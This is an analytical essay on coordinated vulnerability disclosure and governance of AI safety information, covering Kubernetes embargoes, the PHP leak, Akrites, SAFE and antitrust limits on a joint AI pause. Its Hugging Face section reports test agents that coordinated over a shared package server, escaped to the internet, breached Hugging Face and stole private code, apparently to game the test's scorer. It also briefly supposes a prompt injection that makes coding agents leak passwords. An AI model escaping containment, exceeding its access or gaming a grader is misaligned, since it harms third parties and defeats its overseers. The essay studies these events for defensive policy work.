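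### How Kubernetes handles a flaw

Kubernetes, the Linux Foundation project for managing software across many servers, shows how an open project keeps a secret for a limited time. Under its published security policy, a serious flaw goes through these steps:

1. A researcher reports the flaw privately, by email or through a website that pays rewards for such reports.
2. The Security Response Committee, a small group of experienced contributors, confirms the flaw and brings in a few developers who know the affected code.
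3. The developers write and test a fix in private. The committee discusses a publication date with the researcher but has the final say.
4. The committee can warn a private list of distributors, the companies that package Kubernetes for customers, so that they can prepare their own updates.
5. On the agreed date, the project publishes the fix and an advisory explaining who needs it.

This process is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. The Kubernetes project expects to publish a flaw with a simple fix about seven days after it is reported, while harder cases can take a few weeks.

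To join the private list, a distributor must maintain a certified version of Kubernetes that people outside its organisation use, have a public record of fixing security problems, and get an existing member to vouch for it. A hospital that runs Kubernetes would not qualify, even if an attack would hurt it badly. Keeping the list small makes a leak less likely, and one distributor can protect thousands of customers.

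Members may share the information only with colleagues who need to know, and may use it only to fix the flaw for their users. A member that leaks must immediately tell the committee what got out and who received it. The committee then reviews what went wrong and can remove a member that keeps leaking. Removal is a mild penalty, but a removed distributor would get no early warning of the next serious flaw.

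Many other projects warn distributors through a shared private list called "distros", which has long limited embargoes to 14 days. The limit protects the public by preventing a company from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely while it delays the repair.

### The PHP embargo

Embargoes depend on trust, which can fail quickly, as it did in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. PHP is not a Linux Foundation project, but it used the same basic process for flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

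*PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) gives a timeline of the disclosure. The security company Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August under an OpenAI programme. Another company, Wiz, followed with a report on 24 August, and in September OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem and further ways to exploit it. The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, when their reference numbers leaked. PHP then made its release a day early, while distributors were still preparing their updates. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video demonstrating an attack.

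Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, had received the patch under embargo as a distributor. On the morning of 21 October, it published software containing the fix more than six hours before the planned release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release, saying that attacks had already begun. Gooding (2026) reported in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo. The foundation said its team had found no working public exploit.

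Both accounts could be true. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out. That attempt may have failed, and a criminal with a working method has no reason to publish it. Chainguard's early release protected its own customers but also gave attackers a copy of the fix to study while everyone else was still waiting for it.

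An embargo needs a rule for what happens when attacks start. Members could agree that any of them may call for immediate publication and that a named person will decide within an hour. Otherwise each company will decide for itself, and one that sells early protection has a commercial reason to publish first.

In 2008, when Dan Kaminsky coordinated the repair of a serious flaw in the internet's domain name system, a security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. A leak can now contain much less and still do damage, because a warning that used to be too vague to help an attacker may be enough to direct a search. Lorenc said that a researcher had mentioned an upcoming PHP flaw, and that his team used a frontier model to find the flaws itself within hours. He had an interest in showing that the secret was already out, but the claim is plausible.

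### Akrites

Akrites is an attempt to run coordinated disclosure for many projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 25 June with founding members including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its shared team receives reports, removes duplicates, prepares fixes and coordinates their publication.

Open-source projects need help handling a surge of security reports, many of them duplicates. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds said the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The OpenSSL team told Infosecurity Magazine that the reports and enquiries it receives each month had risen from about nine to roughly 70 (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, 2026). Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, who is also Akrites' chief technology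 officer, said in August that he had already received thousands of reports and that about 30% were duplicates.

Each report to Akrites starts at "TLP:RED", the most restrictive level of a common labelling system for sensitive information. Only the team assigned to the case can see it, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. This default is sensible because a member such as Google has no automatic right to read everything.

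Those case teams will still include people with divided loyalties. Each member must pay a fee and provide one to ten engineers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. If a bank's engineer learns of a flaw in software the bank uses, the engineer will want to protect the bank immediately. The launch announcement and the founders' open letter do not say whether engineers may do this, or what confidentiality agreement they sign.

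Chainguard's position is even more awkward because it is a founding member of Akrites and also runs Athena, a rival coalition that gives its members privately repaired software before the flaws are disclosed. A member of both could learn of a flaw through Akrites and be tempted to fix it for Athena's members first. Akrites could prevent this by adopting and publishing Kubernetes' rule that members may use a report only for its original purpose.

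The founders have not announced a maximum embargo either. In practice, its length will depend largely on how long the repair takes. In *Re*, a message to a public security mailing list, response team director Perron (2026) explained that Akrites will normally check a finding and prepare a patch before any disclosure. Perron said Akrites would then use each project's existing process and was working on how to fit in with the distros list. That list handles only the last stage, after a project has a fix, so its 14-day limit would not restrict the earlier work.

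A long queue of unfixed flaws would itself be dangerous. Varun Badhwar, whose company Endor Labs is a founding member, said that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws confirmed in recent months. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it benefits from alarming figures. But if the number is even roughly right, Akrites could end up holding secret details of many exploitable flaws, which any intelligence agency would want to steal. Robinson said experts from member companies would test the platform's security before it began taking automated reports, which he expected in September.

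Akrites plans to return finished repairs to the original projects. If a critical package has no maintainer, Akrites will publish the repair itself as "maintainer of last resort". Its process also includes preparing public advisories, according to Help Net Security's *Critical open-source projects get a new security framework* (2026). Robinson said the finished platform, based on one from Carnegie Mellon University, would be open source. Outsiders could inspect how it works without seeing the reports inside it.

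This broadly fits official advice. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four allied agencies told software suppliers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). A silent fix leaves customers unaware that they need to update quickly. The agencies also said suppliers should never put security advisories behind a paywall.

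Once a repair is published, however, attackers can compare the old and new code to work out the flaw, so users need to install the patch before attackers exploit it. The Akrites founders' letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, warns that AI makes this comparison much faster and promises to measure success by how many systems install a patch. Akrites therefore wants to help operators of critical infrastructure before attackers can reach them. That could mean telling power companies and hospitals about some flaws early, but the letter also warns that every additional party makes a leak more likely. Akrites will have to decide, probably case by case, whether preparing more operators is worth the added risk of a leak.

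### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Akrites uses AI to deal with flaws in ordinary software. SAFE would deal with failures of AI systems, such as an agent that breaks into another company's servers. The Open Secure AI Alliance published the draft SAFE guidelines for comment on 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

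Under the draft, an organisation would report an incident or near miss in confidence. SAFE would analyse it, notify anyone affected and look for the same failure elsewhere. A review would cover the model and its safeguards, tools, monitoring and human operators. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other companies to use. The Linux Foundation says the exchange should have independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls its findings.

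It is less clear how much companies would have to report. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the framework would require participants to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records. The Linux Foundation describes the exchange as a way to learn "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement". Participants could accept a duty to report when they join, but a company worried about that duty could stay out.

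The foundation's model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. It has succeeded in large part because NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Neither protection applies to accidents or crimes.

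SAFE would struggle to copy either feature. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a report about an unusually capable model might identify the model's owner even without a name. The Linux Foundation also can't promise leniency from regulators or stop someone from suing over what a report reveals. Neutral staff could help by reading the full reports and giving members only the lessons. This would also keep competitors from learning about each other's unreleased products.

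| | Kubernetes | Akrites | SAFE (August 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees a report | The response committee and selected developers, then distributors | The assigned case team at first, then the affected project and its distributors | Not settled in the foundation's summary, beyond notice to affected organisations |
| Under what terms | A published embargo policy | Membership; confidentiality terms absent from the launch documents | Confidential reporting; no agreement announced with the draft |
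| How long it stays private | From about a week to a few weeks | Normally until a patch is ready; no maximum in the launch documents | No period in the foundation's summary |
| What becomes public | The fix and an advisory | The fix, an advisory and the platform's code | Recommendations, tests and detection rules |

Researchers outside these companies often report a flaw to only one developer, even when it affects several. FLARE-AI, a tool that 49 experts from 32 organisations helped to develop, is designed to send a single report to every company the flaw affects. At the demonstration stage, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. SAFE would have the same difficulty with any developer that declined to join.

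### Does openness help defenders more?

The case for publishing software flaws is that secrecy lets companies delay fixing them. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Public details also let customers check whether they are at risk and other developers look for the same mistake in their own code.

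Keeping a flaw secret may not stop attackers from exploiting it. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2012) studied data from 11 million computers and found that attacks on undisclosed flaws went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. AI strengthens this argument because, if several people with the same model can find a flaw in the same week, an embargo hides it mainly from defenders.

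But the same study also provides the best evidence for the other side, because it found that attacks on a flaw rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. A few skilled attackers may know about a flaw for months, but publication reveals it to everyone else, including people who could never have found it themselves. Companies also take time to install patches, and an attacker needs only one company that hasn't installed them.

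Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between these arguments, in which the people who can write the fix learn about a flaw shortly before the public does. The evidence supports this for most software, though AI probably shortens the ideal head start. The ten weeks PHP needed is a long time to keep a flaw secret when a good model can rediscover it overnight. If Akrites can supply tested patches quickly, that will improve security more than stricter confidentiality would.

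### When a patch does not end the danger

An embargo assumes that a repair exists. It has an end date because the information should be much less useful to attackers once people have installed the patch. Some knowledge about AI systems fits this pattern. If a researcher found a prompt that bypassed the safeguards on several companies' models, the companies could keep it private for two weeks, strengthen their models and then publish what they had learned. However, copies of open models downloaded before the fix would still have the flaw.

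Hazardous information is harder to handle because there may be no fix that makes it safe to disclose. If a developer's test of dangerous biological knowledge includes expert answers, neither improving the model's safeguards nor waiting 14 days or a year would make those answers safe to publish, because readers could use them just as well without the model.

Such material needs restrictions with no fixed end. Someone would have to decide who may see it, where they may keep it and what happens to their copies when they change jobs. The Kubernetes policy covers little of this because the members it applies to expect everything important to become public within weeks. OASIS's promise of permanent free access would be a very bad rule for this material, since anything uploaded by mistake would stay public unless the law required its removal.

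Biologists faced this choice in 2011, when two research teams created versions of a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board first recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the results without the details needed to repeat the work. Supporters of full publication argued that laboratories tracking bird flu needed to know which genetic changes to watch for. Opponents worried about deliberate misuse and about accidents in laboratories that repeated the experiments.

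One compromise was to give the full papers only to researchers and health officials who needed them, but experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that such a system would be difficult to set up quickly. The advisory board then reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported their publication, and both journals published them that year. The Dutch government had required Ron Fouchier, the leader of one team, to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, so researchers outside the United States may need a licence even for work they intend to publish.

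The argument for openness is weaker here than for software. A company can install a patch in an afternoon, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes months at best. Defenders gain something from publication, as the flu laboratories did, but an attacker might act on the information sooner. Openness can still be right when the information is already easy to find, or when a summary would give defenders most of the benefit.

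AI developers also have time to prepare, which the flu researchers lacked. SAFE was still a draft in August, so its members could add a category for findings that should never become public, name the people who may see them and choose a secure place to keep them. If they wait until someone reports such a finding, they may learn, as the experts did in 2012, that it is too late to build a system for restricted access and that they must either publish everything or share nothing.

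## Five frontier safety tasks tested against the hosts' rules

Hazardous test answers are an extreme case. Much of the joint work frontier developers need involves less dangerous material, and the hosts' rules suit some of it well. Five tasks cover most of the range. They involve a guide to protecting model weights from theft, an unfixed flaw, a serious incident, dangerous test results for an unreleased model, and a promise to delay training or release.

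For each task, companies would want to know whether the subject is in scope, whether rivals may discuss it and whether they must publish it. They would also want to know who else could demand to see it, who makes the decisions and whether those decisions bind anyone. The answers below are an independent reading of OASIS's Open Project Rules, CoSAI's charter and the Linux Foundation's 2007 antitrust policy. Neither host has endorsed them, and they are not legal advice.

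### Protecting model weights

Suppose CoSAI's sponsors want to write a guide to stopping thieves from copying a model's weights. The guide could usefully recommend limiting how much data can leave the computers that store the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy them over the network. Publishing this advice does little harm, because the limit still works when the thief knows about it.

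Model theft is clearly in scope, since Section 4 of the Coalition for Secure AI's *OP Charter* gives "stealing the model" as its first example of a risk. Rival companies may discuss it because neither host forbids talk about security methods, but they would have to leave out some details. The Linux Foundation's rules for meetings bar discussion of planned changes in capacity, so an engineer shouldn't explain a defence by describing a data centre that their company will open next year.

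Section 9.1 of OASIS's rules would make the drafts public, so nobody would need to demand access. CoSAI's board would decide under Section 12.1 whether to release the guide, and no company would have to follow it.

The guide's main weakness would be its evidence. The best advice would draw on real attempts to steal weights, but few companies would describe those in a public repository. So CoSAI would probably produce sound general guidance that leaves out what thieves have tried.

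### A flaw that nobody has fixed

Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious web page can make three companies' coding agents reveal a user's passwords. All three companies need to know before attackers do, and none has a fix.

CoSAI's charter covers the attack, which is a form of prompt injection. But CoSAI is the wrong place to handle it, because under Section 9.1 the report would be public. CoSAI could usefully write about the flaw once the companies have repaired it.

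A Linux Foundation project can keep the report private, as Kubernetes does. If the flaw were in an open-source component that all three agents used, Akrites could coordinate the repair. For flaws in the companies' own products, the Open Secure AI Alliance might be a better fit. When the alliance launched, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the group would build on Akrites and OpenSSF's work and focus largely on finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities in AI products. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong to Akrites and not to the alliance, so the alliance would have to bring in non-members to handle flaws in many of the most popular agents.

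An embargo also needs a shared release date for the fix. Read literally, the Linux Foundation's ban on discussing the "introduction dates of particular products" could cover the date of a repaired version. A court probably wouldn't object to a short delay that protects customers. Still, the companies should record that they agreed only on the repair, in case one of them releases new features on the same day.

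A fourth company with the same flaw might demand the report under the policy's section on membership, which protects outsiders from significant disadvantage. The simplest answer is to give the report to every company that has to fix the flaw, member or not, and to no one else. The response team would then set the publication date. The team could bind only those who had accepted its embargo, and its main penalty for breaking the embargo would be exclusion next time.

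### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet freely, but they shared an internal server running Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. They used the server to exchange messages and then exploited flaws in it to get online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then ran code in Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

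METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of these agents had been attempting tasks that turned out to be impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

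OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

- **26 May:** Agents got online through a flaw in Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue.
- **5–6 July:** After the server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The tests resumed on 7 July.
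- **8–13 July:** Agents found another flaw, got online again and broke into Hugging Face.
- **16–21 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July and told the public the next day.

Another developer that gave its agents a shared package server would have benefited most from a warning in late June. The warning could have left out logs, the model's name and the details of any flaw, because the developer needed to know only that agents were using such a server to communicate and get online. The developer could then have isolated its agents from one another and watched the server more closely.

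By 6 July, the developer would also have wanted to know that the server was Artifactory. OpenAI (2026) left the name out of its first public notice on 21 July, which was reasonable while JFrog was working on a fix, and added it on 28 July. The full technical report appeared on 26 August, 60 days after the June alert.

However, an exchange like SAFE might not have helped in June, because OpenAI had not recognised how serious the problem was. Even after the server failed, the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn about the message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A duty to report serious incidents would not have covered a problem that staff thought was minor. SAFE's draft also covers near misses, but the exchange would need to define them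 simply enough for an on-call engineer to recognise one.

Understanding the cause requires information that is much more sensitive. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of its training took place while agents could use the message board. A competitor would need these facts to judge whether its own models might behave similarly, but they also reveal how OpenAI trains its models.

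CoSAI's charter covers the failure to isolate the agents, but probably not their willingness to cheat. The logs contained stolen passwords, so Section 9.1 rules out putting them in CoSAI's repositories in either case.

The Linux Foundation's policy would allow a discussion of how the agents escaped. It bars discussion of a company's plans for the design and characteristics of its products, but it is unclear whether this covers a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The ban applies more clearly to a second model that regained control of the server on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, so a detailed account of its training could reveal information about an upcoming product to competitors.

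In practice, OpenAI decided what outsiders could learn. Investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at its offices and read over a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, had the right to remove non-public information from their report, and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators said they had noted in the report where OpenAI removed anything important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

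This arrangement produced far more information than a public project could have, but it depended on OpenAI's consent. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs. SAFE could make such access a condition of membership, but that would not bind a developer that stayed out, as OpenAI had.

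### Test results for an unreleased model

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, up from 20% for its current model. If it shared this result, other developers using similar methods could expect the same jump and strengthen their safeguards in time. But they would also learn that a competitor was ahead, and might speed up their own work.

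The Linux Foundation's policy bars this exchange more clearly than the previous one. A score on a hacking test is a characteristic of a planned product, and the date of the test suggests when the product will be ready. OASIS's Antitrust Guidelines are less specific, but OASIS staff could reasonably object too.

Whether a dangerous-capability test falls within CoSAI's scope depends on the danger. Section 4 of its charter excludes malware generation, but under Section 8 the defenders workstream is meant to prepare for the offensive abilities of "current and potential AI models". Cyber results could therefore arguably inform its work, though results about biological weapons probably could not. Section 9.1 would make either kind of score public, possibly along with the questions and the model's answers.

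A small developer outside a Linux Foundation group might cite the policy's membership section to demand the results, arguing that it needs them to compete. That rule makes sense for a report on software, but applying it here would spread information that is safer with fewer people.

Companies can share the test itself more easily than the results. A coalition could publish the method and the type of task while keeping the dangerous answers private, and each developer could run the test on its own models. Even sharing the test affects competition because, as aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. The coalition should therefore let independent experts set the threshold, or at least require their approval.

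Developers have shared test results through direct arrangements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The models were already public, which avoided most of the problem of revealing sensitive information to a competitor. For unreleased models, an outside tester could keep the scores private and tell other developers only that some model had crossed an agreed danger level. Competitors might still guess whose model it was, but they would not learn its score or release date.

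In each of these arrangements, the developer decides whether to take part. A confidentiality agreement can bind those who receive the results, but neither host's rules require a developer to share results or to delay a model that does badly.

### A joint promise to slow down

Calls for a slowdown grew during 2026. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

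In an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of their work. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

Holland & Knight explains that the first step in Amodei's plan is to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to each company's systems. This would not need a waiver, because a company can arrange it alone. A joint limit, however, requires an agreement, which the hosts' rules prevent at almost every point.

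Neither host is set up to address when a developer should stop training, since CoSAI's charter is about security and the Linux Foundation exists to support open technology. CoSAI could perhaps publish general advice on the question, because its risk governance workstream has proposed work on responsible scaling policies. A commitment to follow that advice would be harder to arrange, because the Linux Foundation's meeting rules forbid rivals to discuss changes in industry production or the launch dates of particular products. The rules' section on standards would also keep the commitment voluntary, and OASIS likewise leaves members free to sell what they like.

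Companies already face legal risk without a formal agreement. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The accusation is unproven, and chief executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything. But any company considering signing a joint commitment will expect a similar lawsuit.

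### The legal argument over a pause

Researchers anticipated this conflict. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warned that even beneficial joint work between AI companies could raise antitrust issues, but argued that the right procedures could make such work good for consumers. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined 14 forms of cooperation, some for immediate use and others for when AI was more advanced. They concluded that several could infringe Article 101 of the EU treaty and suggested ways to reduce the risk.

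Felstead has since applied American law to a wider set of practical proposals, including joint testing, incident sharing and pooled computing power. A pause is the hardest of these to defend, because it most resembles an agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would work as follows:

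1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others.
3. The others stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and look for ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, but a court might condemn a formal agreement *per se*. He thinks separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend. The auditor would run the tests and trigger the pauses, but one company's failure would still limit another's output. Notification, verification and penalties would each make a pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

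Some antitrust lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and qualify as ancillary restraints, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Ancillary restraints are limits that companies accept as a reasonable part of a larger, legitimate project, and courts judge them by their effects.

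Lawrence's argument works best when such a project exists. If several developers ran a joint safety test and agreed to wait two weeks for the results, the wait would be part of the test. A promise to stop all training for six months would be much harder to defend this way. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, similarly said that the companies should have emphasised shared safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence.

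A shared protocol can also break the law if it discourages companies from exceeding it. The European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the antitrust division, warned that AI companies could face similar accusations if they agreed not to use certain safety measures. A joint standard should therefore set a minimum that any company may exceed. The Linux Foundation's policy helps by forbidding agreements that restrict members from adopting other requirements.

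Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, according to Mondaq. Sam Altman acknowledged in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI did pause its own training after the July incident. But a company that pauses alone for long may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Felstead notes that when an open letter in 2023 asked every developer to stop training for six months, none did. Kanter's argument is convincing for ordinary product defects, because customers can switch to a competitor, but it is weaker for dangers that fall mainly on people who never bought the product.

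### Ways around the rules

A coalition's lawyer might argue that the hosts' rules are less strict than they look. The Linux Foundation describes its policy as "conservative", disclaims any duties beyond what antitrust law requires, and lets that law prevail in a conflict. A company could use these clauses to defend a lawful discussion of a flaw or an incident, even if the discussion touched on a forbidden topic. The clauses would not help defend a joint delay, because the law itself is the obstacle. They are also of limited use to an engineer in a meeting, who has to decide quickly without a lawyer in the room. OASIS staff have even less discretion, since their instructions are to stop and ask whenever they are unsure.

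Companies could instead sign a separate confidentiality agreement, which would work well for sharing an unfixed flaw, an incident or a test result. METR's arrangement with OpenAI shows that outsiders can learn a good deal this way. But CoSAI's sponsors could not treat the private talks as CoSAI's work, because Section 9.1 forbids official business on tools that OASIS has not authorised. They would have to do without OASIS's staff and records. An unlawful agreement would still be unlawful if it were secret, and a court might find private talks between competitors more suspicious than public ones.

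The Linux Foundation could also create a closed group, as it has done with Akrites. The group's charter could limit each report to the people who need it, which would solve most of the problems with flaws and some of those with incidents. The group would still have to give the companies it excludes a fair reason. This would be much harder at OASIS under its current rules, which require every Open Project to keep public records. Its directors could change the rules, but the programme would lose the openness that distinguishes it.

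The Frontier Model Forum is already a closed group. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which share safety information under a voluntary arrangement. A small group of developers is a better place than CoSAI to compare incidents or sensitive test results, since each member has similar secrets to protect. But outsiders can't check how well the arrangement works, and Felstead found very few public details about how members share information. A closed group also gives little help to a smaller developer that repeats a member's mistake. The Forum's members would face the same antitrust law as anyone else if they agreed to delay their models.

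Only a government could deal with a developer that refuses to take part. A law could require every frontier developer to report serious incidents to an agency, which could then warn the others without naming the source. A law could also order developers to stop work at a certain level of danger. Felstead considers this the cleanest way to allow a pause, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. He does not expect Congress to act soon, however.

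Official guidance would be quicker but would protect companies less, since it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A full exemption would protect them more, but Hanley and Rao (2026) oppose one in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the companies' request "a ruse". That may be unfair to some of the people asking, but a broad exemption could easily protect ordinary collusion too. A narrow law covering incident reports and test results would carry much less of that risk.

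### The five tasks compared

The first column names the clause that does most to settle each answer. "LF" stands for the Linux Foundation.

| Question and main clause | Protecting weights | Unfixed flaw | Serious incident | Unreleased model's test results | Joint delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in CoSAI's scope? (Charter, Section 4) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Arguably for cyberattacks; probably not for biology | No, beyond general advice |
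| May rivals discuss it? (LF policy, meetings) | Yes | Yes, including the date of the fix | Yes, except details of planned products | The method, but not the results | No |
| Must it be public? (OASIS rules, Section 9.1) | Yes, with little harm | At OASIS, yes; at LF, no | At OASIS, yes; at LF, no | At OASIS, yes; at LF, no | At OASIS, yes; at LF, not in general |
| Who could demand access? (LF policy, membership) | Nobody needs to | Other companies with the flaw | Excluded companies at a disadvantage | Excluded companies at a disadvantage | Excluded companies, for any shared reports |
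| Who decides? (OASIS rules, Section 12.1, for CoSAI's releases; otherwise outside the OASIS rules) | CoSAI's board | The response team | Mostly the developer involved | The developer | Each company alone |
| Can anyone be bound? (LF policy, standards) | No | Only to an embargo they accept | Only to reporting terms they accept | Only to confidentiality they accept | No |
| Most promising route | A CoSAI guide | A private LF response team | Independent investigators and neutral staff | An outside tester | A law |
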